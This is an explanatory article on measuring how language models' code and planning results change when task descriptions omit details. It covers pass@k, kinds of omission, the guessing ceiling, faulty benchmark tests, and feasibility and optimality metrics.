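# How language models perform when details are left out of a task description

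## What it means to leave details out of a task description

People use language models to write software, draw up plans and carry out office work, and they give the instructions in ordinary language. These instructions, called the task description, usually leave something out, such as a limit, an unusual case, the format of the answer or the quantity to minimize. To measure the effect of these gaps, researchers delete a detail from a complete description, run the model on both versions and compare the results. They need to know exactly what the deletion did to the task, because deleting a few words can leave the task unchanged, make it less strict or turn it into a different task.

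### From a description to a result

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the text reaches a stopping point. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave Codex, an OpenAI model, the opening line of a Python function and a docstring (a short comment in plain English on what the function should do), and Codex wrote the body. Models write plans and schedules in the same way. An agent is a model that works over many steps with tools such as a terminal. It works in a loop in which the model writes a command, a program called the harness runs it, and the output is added to the text that the model continues.

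A model keeps generating text when the description leaves out a detail. For example, a sorting function must use ascending or descending order, so the model writes one of them, and its training has made one more likely than the other. A model's default behaviour is what it does about a point that the description leaves open. A model can also reply with a question, but in a test like the one Chen and colleagues ran, nobody is there to answer it.

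Whether the default is right depends on the requirements. For the study of gaps, a requirement is best defined as a condition that an acceptable result must meet, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines it more narrowly as a statement that expresses a need with its constraints and conditions, which rules out unwritten requirements. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort missing details by their role. A description may lack the goal (what to deliver), a constraint (whether the "top customers" are top by revenue or by number of orders), an input (which database to use) or the context (who "the team" that should get the report is).

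### Tests and pass rates

Chen and colleagues judged each program by running it rather than comparing its text with a reference solution, because many different programs behave identically. They wrote a collection of 164 problems, HumanEval, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. A test is an input and the output that a correct program must return. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test, and the model does not see the tests used for scoring. LiveCodeBench, a later collection of contest problems, averages 17 tests per problem, according to *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026). Its problems come with a few public examples, which the agents in *Agents that Matter* (2026) could run, but separate hidden tests determined the result.

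Tests check only some of a task's requirements. In *OJBench* (2025), another benchmark of contest problems, every model's score fell as the number of tests rose, because small sets of tests had let wrong programs through. A researcher can therefore delete a requirement that no test checks and see no change in the score, but programs are still graded on any deleted requirement that the tests do check.

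The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew n programs per problem, with n at least as large as k, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all wrong. If two of ten programs are correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Chen and colleagues showed that the shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, which gives 0.67, is biased. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still uses the unbiased formula unchanged.

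A model's pass@1 and pass@k scores can differ widely. In 2021, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. A model that spreads its attempts over several readings of an incomplete description can do badly on pass@1 and well on pass@k, but a user who takes the first answer gets the pass@1 success rate.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents on incomplete tasks, adds a stricter measure that counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all k runs. An agent that succeeds in exactly one of three runs on every task has a pass@3 of 100%, but its rate of success in all three runs is zero. An agent that succeeds in all three runs on a third of the tasks and never on the rest has the same average success rate, but scores 33% on both measures.

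### What omission does to the permitted results

A description permits some results and excludes others. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, put this in the language of sets. Let M be the set of all possible outputs, and let each requirement be a function c that gives 1 for an output that meets it and 0 for an output that does not. Some requirements are explicit in the description. Others are implicit: the writer expects them without stating them. The acceptable results are those that meet both kinds:

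$$A=\{\,y\in M : c(y)=1 \text{ for every } c\in C_{\text{exp}}\cup C_{\text{imp}}\,\}$$

Let P be the set of results that meet the explicit requirements alone. P contains A and is usually larger. Omitting a detail moves a requirement from the explicit list to the implicit one. A stays the same because the writer still wants the same thing, but P usually grows because fewer explicit requirements exclude results. P stays the same only if the remaining requirements already imply the omitted one, in which case the original description was redundant. When P grows, a model working from the shortened description can produce a result that meets every explicit requirement but falls outside A, and so fails.

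Wagner and colleagues also apply the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, to show that the output cannot carry more information about what this particular writer had in mind than the description did. A model can still produce an output in A if it has learned what people usually want, which is why many missing details do no harm.

Other edits change P differently. Take a small description and the list 3, −5, 1:

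| Edit | Wording | Permitted answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Return the positive numbers of the list in ascending order | 1, 3 |
| Paraphrase | Give back every number above zero, smallest first | 1, 3 |
| Omission | Return the positive numbers of the list, sorted | 1, 3 or 3, 1 |
| Ambiguity | Return the positive numbers of the list in order | 1, 3 if "in order" means sorted; 3, 1 if it means as they stand in the list |
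| Contradiction | Return the positive numbers of the list in ascending order, largest first | none |
| Changed task | Return the numbers of the list in ascending order | −5, 1, 3 |

The paraphrase changes nearly every word but leaves P unchanged. The contradiction leaves P empty, because no answer meets both conditions. Omission and ambiguity allow the same two answers for different reasons. "Sorted" has one meaning that both answers fit, while "in order" has two meanings, each of which allows only one answer. Huang and colleagues make the same distinction in their agent tasks. Where the original task asks for a line count, the ambiguous version asks for a suitable summary, and the version with missing details names the file but doesn't say what to produce.

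Not every study distinguishes ambiguous, contradictory and incomplete descriptions. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) calls a description ambiguous if it has more than one interpretation, contradictory if some of its statements conflict, and incomplete if it does not define the response to every class of input that can occur. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses "underspecified" only for descriptions that omit essential requirements. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) uses it for any description that admits several feasible programs, and includes ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory texts. A figure for "underspecified" descriptions can therefore combine results for all three kinds.

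Anyone who deletes details by machine can accidentally produce a changed task, the case in the last row. Pu and colleagues give the example of "find me all users between the age of 18-34", which becomes "find me all users". The only right answer to the shorter request is a list of all users, which is a wrong answer to the original. The age range was part of the definition of what to find, not a separate condition on the result. Deleting it therefore replaced the right answer with a different one, instead of allowing more answers as an omission would. Pu and colleagues discard such cases, because an agent that does exactly what the new text requires should not count as having failed. They found 18 among 233 shortened descriptions in one of their sources.

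Some gaps are not defects. Wagner and colleagues separate gaps that the writer cares about from gaps to which the writer is indifferent, as with "use any reasonable color scheme". When the writer is indifferent, there is no hidden requirement, and variation is acceptable by design. Programmers even leave such gaps deliberately. The course notes for MIT's *6.005 — Software Construction* advise against describing a search function as one that "goes down the array until it finds" a value, since that wording suggests that the function must return the lowest matching position, which the writer may not have intended. In intermediate cases, a writer may trust the other party's judgement within limits, or find out only on seeing the result that a point mattered. A benchmark doesn't make these distinctions, because its tests come from the full description, so every deleted requirement that they check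 counts as one the writer cares about.

### One example in full: the k-avoiding array

*Determine the Minimum Sum of a k-avoiding Array*, an exercise on the programming practice site LeetCode, gives two integers, n and k. An array of distinct positive integers is k-avoiding if no two of its elements add up to k. The program must return the smallest possible sum of a k-avoiding array of length n.

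For n = 5 and k = 4, the array can't contain both 1 and 3, because they add up to 4. It can contain 2, since making 4 would take a second 2. The array with the smallest sum is 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, which adds up to 18. Using 3 instead of 1 gives 20. A program can find the answer by counting up from 1 and adding each number i to the array unless k − i is already in it.

Deleting the word "distinct" before "positive integers" makes five ones a valid array, since 1 + 1 is not 4, and the sum is 5. For almost every k, the whole program becomes "return n". The exception is k = 2, where the deletion makes another phrase, "two distinct elements", ambiguous. That phrase was clear as long as all entries differed, but with repeated entries it may mean different values or different positions. If it means values, five ones are still allowed and the sum is 5. If it means positions, the array can contain only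 one 1, and the best array is 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, with a sum of 9.

Deleting "positive" as well leaves the problem with no answer, because the sum then has no minimum. Five copies of −100 give −500, five copies of −1,000 give −5,000, and so on.

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, print a version with both words removed but keep the sample results. One sample gives 18 for n = 5 and k = 4. That rules out repeated positive numbers, which would give 5; arbitrary integers, which would give no answer; and distinct integers from zero upwards, where 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 would give 14. Two samples cannot prove a rule, since infinitely many rules fit them, but hardly any natural reading other than the original fits. LeetCode's page also prints the array 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 beside the sample.

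Whether an edit counts as an omission therefore depends on the whole description, including the samples, and on how the solver interprets missing details. A solver could read "an array of integers" as allowing any integers, in which case the shortened prose contradicts the sample, or as leaving the kind of integer unspecified, in which case the sample supplies it. Without the samples, a solver who reads the prose literally would be solving a different task.

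The same page limits n and k to at most 50. This limit is an assumption about the inputs, so deleting it has the opposite effect. Read strictly, the shortened description permits fewer programs, because a program must now handle any n.

### When the core is kept and the result still changes

Researchers who shorten a task description try to keep the main goal, by which a reader recognises the task. Similarity in meaning between the short and full versions is a poor guide to whether the shortening is harmless. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) reproduces the common scale for measuring this similarity, which runs from 0 to 5. A score of 4 means that "some unimportant details differ" and a score of 3 means that "some important information differs/missing", so anyone choosing between them must already know which details are important.

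Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, argue that the overall similarity of two sentences is ill-defined until someone names the aspect to compare. A sentence about a windsurfer and one about a surfer on a wave are similar in that both involve a board, but differ in what propels it. They write overall similarity as a weighted sum over aspects, with weights that each judge chooses privately. In a programming task, the tests determine how much each detail matters, and the person who writes the description may weight the same details quite differently.

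Larbi and colleagues deleted "triangular" from a request for the volume of a triangular prism. The task was still to compute the volume of a prism, but the model now wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input, whereas the original task was to calculate that area from the triangle's measurements. The formula is correct for every prism, but a caller who has only the triangle's measurements can't use the function.

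The detail that decides whether an agent succeeds may be about how it does the task rather than what it produces. In one task from Huang and colleagues, an agent must set a directory's access permissions, and certain credential files are off limits. If the description leaves out that restriction, the agent can set every permission correctly and still fail because it opened a forbidden file. The "result" of such a task therefore has to include the agent's actions.

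Richter and Papadakis give an example of a task description that lacked a detail even though nobody had deleted one. The problem, from a widely used set of short Python exercises called MBPP, is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimal numbers and strings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest integer, which the description doesn't specify. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and a word, the model's answer would be 7.5 and the required answer would be 3.

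The "complete" description against which researchers measure a shortened one may have gaps too. Meyer (2019), in *Are my requirements complete?*, concedes that nobody can be sure of having included everything. He prefers a criterion from an IEEE standard that people can check, which is whether the document defines the software's response to every class of input that can occur. Even ordinary sentences fall short of this. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2023) show a comment on a function that checks whether one list appears as a sub-sequence in another, followed by the case in which both lists are empty. The comment makes the main task clear but leaves out the answer for this case, so a single test with two empty lists can decide whether a program passes.

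## How details are removed, and what a lower score then shows

The outcome of a deletion experiment depends on which details the researchers remove and how they remove them. The tests usually still check those details, so a model can lose points for failing to guess something that is no longer in the task description.

### Five ways to remove a detail

| Operation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
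| Delete one requirement | Insert 0 between every two neighbouring numbers of the list | Insert 0 into the list |
| Use vaguer words | Sort the names in results.csv | Arrange the names in the file |
| Summarise to a word limit | Compute running totals, so that 1, 7, 4 gives 1, 8, 12; for an empty list, return an empty list | Compute running totals |
| Mask a block of sentences | Read the file. Skip blank lines. Sort the rest. Number them. Print them. | Read the file. Number them. Print them. |
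| Include only a chosen subset of requirements | Suggest a trip, keep a friendly tone, make no bookings, mention visas, warn about the weather | Suggest a trip, keep a friendly tone, make no bookings |

Akli and colleagues had GPT-5-mini delete one explicit constraint from each problem, such as a bound on a value, an ordering rule, an edge case or an output format. Larbi and colleagues instructed GPT-4 more loosely, to leave out at least one essential requirement. In their example, a function that sorts a list of integers in ascending order becomes one that takes a list and returns it sorted, which omits both the type of the elements and the direction of the sort. If a program then fails, the score alone doesn't show which omission caused the failure.

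Vague wording still mentions a detail but no longer specifies it. Akli and colleagues replaced "sort" with "arrange" and renamed a parameter from "delimiter" to "filler". Pu and colleagues replaced the name of a particular file with "the file", or used a generic phrase such as "appropriate format". They found that this can be harder for agents than deleting the detail. Agents often confidently choose a file when the wording is vague, but they may ask when a detail is obviously missing.

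Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, first had GPT-4.1 expand each problem description into a highly detailed one, using the original text and a reference solution, and then had a smaller model condense it to between 10 and 200 words. They also masked a continuous block of 20% to 80% of the sentences, at four positions, and in other versions kept a random selection of paragraphs. Their shortest version has no description, only the line of code that gives the function's name and inputs. These methods show how the score changes with the amount of detail, but they are less useful for measuring how much a particular requirement affects the score. Masking a block at the beginning can also remove the core of the task.

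Yang and colleagues collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks and wrote prompts that each included only ten of them. They treated each list as a ring and put ten neighbouring requirements into each prompt, so each requirement appeared in half of the prompts. They then checked each requirement separately and compared how often outputs met it when the prompt included it and when it didn't. Because every prompt has the same number of requirements, this comparison avoids a weakness of plain deletion, which shortens the text as well as removing a requirement.

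### Checks that a sound experiment needs

The hidden tests must stay the same. Akli and colleagues edited the descriptions but left the tests, reference solutions and scoring program unchanged. Any change in pass@1 then comes from the edit or from chance, since a model can write different programs on different runs.

The model must also be able to solve the task when given the full description. Otherwise, its failure on the short version is weak evidence that the missing details mattered. Zi and colleagues required a pass@1 of at least 0.8 on the most detailed version of every problem, and had to rewrite or regenerate 25 of 120 scientific computing descriptions to meet that threshold. Pu and colleagues kept a software task only if each of three models had solved it at least once in three runs. This requirement and a minimum number of tests per task cut one benchmark from 731 tasks to 100.

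Choosing tasks by past success can exaggerate the effect of deleting details. If a filter keeps tasks that a model solves at least once in three runs, a task the model solves half the time has a 7 in 8 chance of being kept. In three new runs on the same full text, the model has a 1 in 8 chance of failing every time. Researchers who skip those new runs will attribute such failures to the deletion. In Pu and colleagues' study, the three models used to filter one set of tool-use tasks have a baseline of exactly 100% on that set, while two other models reached 87% and 93%. Some of the first three models' later losses may therefore be unrelated to the missing details.

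Researchers also have to check the edits. Akli and colleagues used a second model as a judge, and it classified 89% of the deletions in HumanEval and 85% of those in LiveCodeBench as removing exactly one requirement and changing nothing else. Three researchers checked a sample of 100 edits of all kinds and agreed with the judge on 97% of them. "One requirement" is loosely defined, though, since a single edit removed both "distinct" and "positive" from the k-avoiding array problem. The model also rated only 61% of the shortened LiveCodeBench problems as reading like something a developer might write, which limits what they show about real users. Larbi and colleagues had five researchers read every edited description. They found the intended flaw in 93% and repaired the rest by hand. Pu and colleagues screened for changed tasks for the same reason.

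The last check is to use a paraphrase of the full description as a control, because new wording can lower a score even when the meaning is unchanged. In *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language*, Uniyal, Singh and colleagues reworded descriptions from MBPP and left the tests as they were. The share of problems that models solved at least once in 25 attempts fell by 4.5%, or about three percentage points, averaged over five models. They concluded that the models remember the original phrasing. The rewording also removed ambiguities and instructions such as "using regex" that no test checked, so it wasn't a pure paraphrase. Still, if deleting a detail lowers a score by three points, the change of wording could account for the whole loss. Akli and colleagues' vague-word edits are a partial control, because they keep every constraint in the text, but vaguer words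 can lose information too.

### The guessing ceiling

An experiment can pass all of these checks and still measure the model unfairly. If the tests cover a requirement that was removed from the description, some drop in the score is unavoidable.

Suppose a shortened description asks for a sorted list, and 80% of the people who would write it want ascending order and the rest want descending order. A solver that can't ask which order is wanted does best by always choosing ascending, which succeeds 80% of the time. This is the guessing ceiling, the best success rate that any solver, human or machine, could reach from the shortened description without asking.

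More generally, let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities of the requester's possible intentions, given the shortened description. Let qᵢ be the probability that the solver builds what intention i calls for. If each result suits only one intention, the solver's expected success rate is

$$\sum_i q_i\,p_i \;\le\; \max_i p_i$$

The inequality holds because the qᵢ add up to at most 1, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. Sometimes one result suits several intentions. A search function that returns the lowest matching position satisfies both the people who want that position and the people who don't care which one they get. The ceiling is then the largest total probability that a single result can cover. With Aᵢ as the set of results that are acceptable under intention i, it is

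$$\max_{y}\sum_{i\,:\,y\in A_i} p_i$$

A solver can score below the ceiling even if it judges every probability correctly. Suppose 80% of requesters want a list in ascending order and 20% want it in descending order. A model that varies its answer in the same proportions matches the requester with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Always sorting in ascending order would score 12 points higher. The ceiling applies only to single attempts, because a solver with two attempts can submit one list in each order and always be right once.

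Some benchmark tasks are almost impossible to pass from the description alone. One MBPP problem asks for a function to find sequences of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, but the tests require it to return "Found a match!", which nobody could guess. Uniyal and colleagues wrote additional sets of tests that accept other sensible forms of answer, such as true or false, or the matching text itself. Changing only the tests raised the share of problems that GPT-4-turbo solved at least once in 25 attempts from 66% to 90%. Many of its earlier failures were therefore reasonable programs that returned answers in a form the original tests rejected.

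The guessing ceiling separates the unavoidable part of a loss from the avoidable part. Suppose a model passes 90% of tasks with the full text, and the guessing ceiling for the shortened text is 0.8. If the model's ordinary mistakes are equally common whether or not the best guess is right, it should pass 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% by always making the best guess. If it actually passes 60%, then 18 of the 30 points it lost were unavoidable without asking for the missing details, and it could have kept the other 12 by guessing better.

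The prediction depends on that assumption about ordinary mistakes. It is 80% if they all fall on tasks where the best guess is wrong anyway, and 70% if they all fall on tasks where it is right, so the avoidable part of the loss is between 10 and 20 points. An error in the ceiling also changes the prediction. With a ceiling of 0.7, the prediction is 63%, and only 3 points of the loss were avoidable.

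### Three causes of a drop

A shortened description can lower a score because the model lacks information that no solver could recover. The edit may also have removed a cue, a familiar phrase that led the model to an answer it had memorised in training. Or the missing detail may be one that a competent person would have filled in and the model didn't. Three experiments separate these causes, and each cause predicts a different pattern of results:

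| Experiment | Lost information | Lost cue to a memorised answer | Failure to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the full description and remove nothing | Score holds | Score falls | Score holds |
| Add the missing detail back in new words | Score recovers | Score stays low | Score recovers |
| Give the shortened text to competent people who can't ask | They fail too | They pass | They pass |

A real drop in score can have all three causes at once, so the results will rarely be this clear. Accepting every answer that fits the shortened text, as Uniyal and colleagues did for the form of the answer, works like adding the detail back. It raises the score whether the missing detail was impossible to infer or just easy to miss, so only the comparison with people can distinguish those two cases.

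Memory can also raise a score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from a benchmark of 500 repair tasks taken from real Python projects. The tests for one task require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't in the description. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter had probably appeared around version 4.1 of the software. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had considered almost impossible. A model with this kind of knowledge can score above the guessing ceiling, so a deletion experiment on familiar tasks may underestimate the loss. New tasks reduce this problem. Richter and Papadakis used 182 LiveCodeBench problems published after the training cutoffs of all their models.

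Failure to infer is the hardest cause to establish. Yang and colleagues counted a missing requirement as guessed if at least 98% of a model's outputs met it anyway. Models guessed 41.1% of missing requirements overall. They guessed 70.7% of those about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply in special circumstances, such as warning about the weather. The low figure could come from poor inference or from requirements that few people would guess. A good travel agent would probably mention a typhoon season without a reminder, but nobody gave travel agents the same prompts.

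In OpenAI's 2026 audits, software engineers judged whether each task was fair. In the later audit they could see the tests and the reference solution, which makes it hard to judge how guessable a detail is. A proper human baseline would instead have engineers write code from the description alone and then run the hidden tests on it.

### Tests that demand unstated behaviour

The guessing ceiling also matters for benchmarks with unshortened descriptions, because these may already have gaps. OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, solutions had to be written in one particular way to pass the tests. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that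 isn't in the description, so an otherwise correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two other bugs that the developers fixed at the same time.

The audit selected tasks on which a model had trouble, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks amount to about 16% of all 500. Still, the audit shows that faulty tasks are concentrated among the hard ones. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports the same pattern in another set of repair tasks, where faulty tasks made up a much larger share of those a model never solved than of those it solved often. A researcher who picks the hardest tasks for a deletion experiment will therefore pick many whose full descriptions are already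 incomplete.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced a benchmark in which people added a list of requirements and an interface (the names and inputs of the functions that the tests call) to each task. When the researchers removed both, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did much worse. The researchers attributed this to the tests, which accept a narrow set of solutions, and so treated the loss as mostly unavoidable. But they removed behavioural requirements together with arbitrary names, and without a human baseline their experiment can't show how much of the loss a good engineer would have avoided.

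In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in this newer benchmark were broken despite the additions. Of the 731 public tasks, agents supervised by humans identified 200 (27.4%) as broken, and engineers, with five reviewing each task, identified 249 (34.1%). The faults included overly strict tests, requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, misleading descriptions, and tests that check too little. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

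A model can still pass some broken tasks. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so even on the lower estimate of how many are broken, the broken tasks it passed must make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Tests that check too little make a task easier to pass, but the agents found that fault in only 4.1% of tasks. In the other broken tasks it passed, the model guessed correctly, remembered the answer, or solved a task that the reviewers had judged too harshly.

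In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a different fault, which is that a benchmark's official tests can miss some requirements. Their system, TestJack, examines programs that have already passed a benchmark. One agent writes tests for the missed requirements and keeps only those that the reference solution passes. Another agent then checks that the task description calls for the tested behaviour. Of 4,487 passing programs from five benchmarks, 34.4% failed at least one of these tests.

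When a new test checks behaviour that the description only implies, Yao and colleagues look at whether most models included it. If most left it out, the researchers attribute the failure to the description and don't count it against the program. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of tasks written from scratch, have underspecified descriptions. No official test checks the behaviour in question, so no model lost points over it. These 29 tasks therefore can't be added to OpenAI's counts of tasks with unfair tests, a fault that Yao and colleagues left out of their study.

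One of these tasks is to add a flag that shows whether a log window is following its newest entry. An empty window with automatic scrolling turned off is at its end but isn't following anything. In that case the reference solution sets the flag to false, while all 30 programs that Yao and colleagues examined set it to true. In another task, the program monitors a server and counts consecutive successful checks after a failure. When the second success completes the recovery, the reference solution reports 0 because it has already reset the counter, while all seven programs reported 2. Both answers are sensible in each task, and one more sentence in the description would have made clear which was expected.

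Yao and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the rule. Models may leave out a behaviour that they identified as necessary, because their training gave no credit for untested work or because their instructions called for minimal changes. They may also misread the description in the same way. Agreement among models is therefore a poor substitute for a human baseline, since it can excuse a mistake that most engineers would have avoided.

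### Descriptions that give the solution away

The opposite fault is to put part of the solution into the description. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines the hints that benchmark designers add to make their tests fair, and proposes revealing only the names that the tests and the solution share, because a correct program can fail if it uses different names. Each hint gives the name, its kind and its location, and, for a function, its inputs. On 68 tasks from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark, these hints raised GPT 5.6 Luna's success rate from 55.9% to 73.5%.

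Longer hints also describe what each part does. For a task that adds a function to choose a language setting, the long hint names the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise, and is thirteen times as long as the short one. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 10.3% of the 68 tasks without hints, 29.4% with short hints and 72.1% with long ones. A model wrote the long descriptions after seeing the reference solution, so part of the gain probably came from being told how to do the work. The size of the gain is very uncertain, because each configuration had a single run per task, and in another experiment the same model solved only 27.9% of the same tasks with hints that gave the same kinds of information in a different layout.

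Leaked solutions also affect what a deletion experiment shows. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) removed different kinds of sentences from bug reports. Most removals made little difference, but agents did worse without the sentences that suggested a fix. They still had to repair the same bug, but with less help on how to do it. Zi and colleagues' experiment has a similar problem, because GPT-4.1 was given the reference solution when it wrote their most detailed descriptions. Even a 25-word summary of one problem lists the steps of a parallel algorithm that the original description didn't contain. Some of the drop in score from shortening such a text therefore comes from losing guidance on method. The guessing ceiling doesn't measure this effect, because every requirement could still be clear.

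### How much a benchmark should spell out

Detailed task descriptions are meant to make tests fairer and scores more meaningful. OpenAI wants a failed task to reflect a real limitation of the model, but a test that requires a function name the model can't guess measures luck or memory. The Qwen Team adds that when developers reward a model for passing tests, a test that rejects correct work trains the model to avoid such work. Removing tasks with unclear descriptions or mismatched tests improved their model's results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

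On the other hand, a description that covers every edge case makes the task a test of following instructions. An experienced engineer doesn't need to be told to keep passwords out of a log file. If a benchmark includes that instruction, we can't tell whether a model would have thought of it, but leaving it out helps only if the benchmark tests for the mistake. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* also argues that hints make tasks easier, so a benchmark stops being useful sooner.

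Much of the disagreement comes from treating all missing details alike. A function name is arbitrary and can't be recovered through skill, so the description should include it or the tests should accept any name. Keeping passwords out of a log is a matter of competence, so there is good reason to test for it without mentioning it in the description. OpenAI similarly distinguishes gaps that a solver can fill by studying the surrounding code from gaps that are unfair. However, its engineers were more likely than its agents to call a task broken, and the two groups often disagreed about the kind of fault. For cases in between, such as the counter that resets on recovery, the fairest way to decide is to give the description to several engineers and see what they build.

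## Measuring the effect: feasibility, optimality and efficiency

A lower pass rate shows that leaving out details hurt performance, but not how. A delivery plan may fail because it breaks a rule, because it wastes fuel, or because the program that produces it takes two weeks to finish. Researchers can tell these failures apart by measuring feasibility, optimality and efficiency separately.

### A delivery route with details missing

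A van leaves depot D, visits customers A, B and C, and returns to D. The distance is 2 between D and A, 4 between D and B, 3 between D and C, 3 between A and B, 4 between A and C, and 2 between B and C. The van must visit B first, and the route must be as short as possible. The shorter of the two routes that visit B first is D-B-C-A-D, with a length of 12.

| Description | Route a model may return | Length | B first? | Optimality gap |
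|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | D-B-C-A-D | 12 | Yes | 0% |
| "B first" left out | D-A-B-C-D | 10 | No | Not counted |
| "As short as possible" left out | D-B-A-C-D | 14 | Yes | 16.7% |

The route of length 10 is a perfect answer to a description without "B first", but it breaks a rule of the full task that the shortened text gives no hint of. A model is more likely to succeed when "as short as possible" is left out, because people who ask for a route usually want a short one. Even a random choice between the two permitted routes would be right half the time.

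Problem size matters when a model has to write a route-planning program. Suppose the complete description sets a limit of 16 customers. If that limit is left out, a model may write a program that tries every order. With the first customer fixed, three customers can be visited in only two orders, but 16 can be visited in 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, which would take 15 days to check at a million per second. A better program stores the shortest way through each subset of customers and needs fewer than 8 million steps for 16 customers. Both programs find the shortest route, so a test with three customers can't distinguish them.

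### The three formulas

A solution is feasible if it obeys every rule of the complete task. For N tasks, let fᵢ be 1 if the answer to task i is feasible and 0 otherwise. The feasibility rate is

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i$$

Optimality concerns the objective, which is the quantity to minimise or maximise. In the van problem it is the length of the route. The optimality gap compares an answer's value Lᵢ with the best feasible value Lᵢ*:

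$$g_i=\frac{L_i-L_i^*}{|L_i^*|}$$

For the route of length 14, this is (14 − 12)/12, or 16.7%. The sign changes if the objective is something to maximise, such as profit.

Joint optimality is the share of all tasks for which the answer is feasible and its gap is practically zero:

$$J=\frac{1}{N}\,\bigl|\{\,i : f_i=1 \text{ and } |g_i|\le\varepsilon\,\}\bigr|$$

Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026), in *ConstraintBench*, set the tolerance ε at 0.1%.

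The gap is meaningful only for feasible answers. The forbidden route of length 10 would have a gap of −16.7%, which would make it look better than the best allowed route. *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that averages the gap over every problem. Applied to the routes of length 10 and 14, it gives an average gap of zero, although both routes are wrong. In practice, the model that Jiang and colleagues trained on solutions from specialised solvers sometimes improved the objective by slightly breaking a rule, for example by serving a little more demand than a vehicle could carry.

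Researchers also have to calculate the best value from the complete task. If they use the description without "B first", they get 10, which gives the forbidden route a gap of 0% and the right one a gap of 20%. Those gaps measure how well the model solved the shortened task, but not how much the omission worsened the result for the person who wanted B first.

This way of scoring plans is older than most of the work on omissions. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's first o1 reasoning models for feasibility, optimality and generalizability, meaning whether they could still plan when arbitrary symbols replaced the names of the actions. On a task in which robots carry objects between rooms, GPT-4 had a success rate of 70% but an optimality rate of only 20%. The smaller o1 model, o1-mini, reached 80% on both, and o1-preview reached 90%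 and 70%. So o1-preview produced more valid plans than o1-mini but fewer optimal ones, though each difference was a single problem out of about ten.

### Valid plans that are far from the best

Tso and colleagues provide stronger evidence that models' answers can be feasible without being optimal. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2-pro and Claude Opus 4.6, 200 planning problems from ten fields. The descriptions were complete, and the models had to answer without running an optimisation program. The researchers used such a program, Gurobi, to prove the best value for each problem.

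In facility location, a model chooses which sites to open and which customers each one serves, at the lowest total cost. The six models averaged 85.0% feasibility on these problems and 0% joint optimality. Half of the 102 feasible plans cost at least 9.41% more than necessary, and the best cost 0.80% more. In production planning, where a model decides how many units of each product to make, feasibility was similar, at 83.3%, but joint optimality was 56.7%. How often a model obeys the rules is therefore a poor guide to how good its valid plans are.

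The descriptions left nothing out, so missing information can't explain the facility location result. If a researcher deletes "at the lowest cost" from such a task and finds a gap of 10%, almost all of it may have been there before the deletion. Joint optimality in facility location is zero at the strict tolerance but rises to 23.3% at a tolerance of 5%. An omission that makes plans 3% more expensive couldn't lower the score at the strict tolerance, where it is already zero, but might lower it at the looser one.

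Gap figures can be based on very few answers. In crew assignment, the six models produced one feasible plan in 120 attempts, so the median gap of 7.04% describes a single plan. The overall averages are also hard to compare because they cover only each model's feasible answers. Claude Opus 4.6's feasible answers reached 96.0% of the best possible value on average, against 95.2% for GPT-5.2-pro, but only 49.0% of Opus's answers were feasible, against 65.0% for GPT-5.2-pro. In vehicle routing, where feasible plans tended to be about 10% too long, Opus produced two feasible plans and GPT-5.2-pro produced 13. Opus's average leaves out its failures on these problems, which could account for part of its lead.

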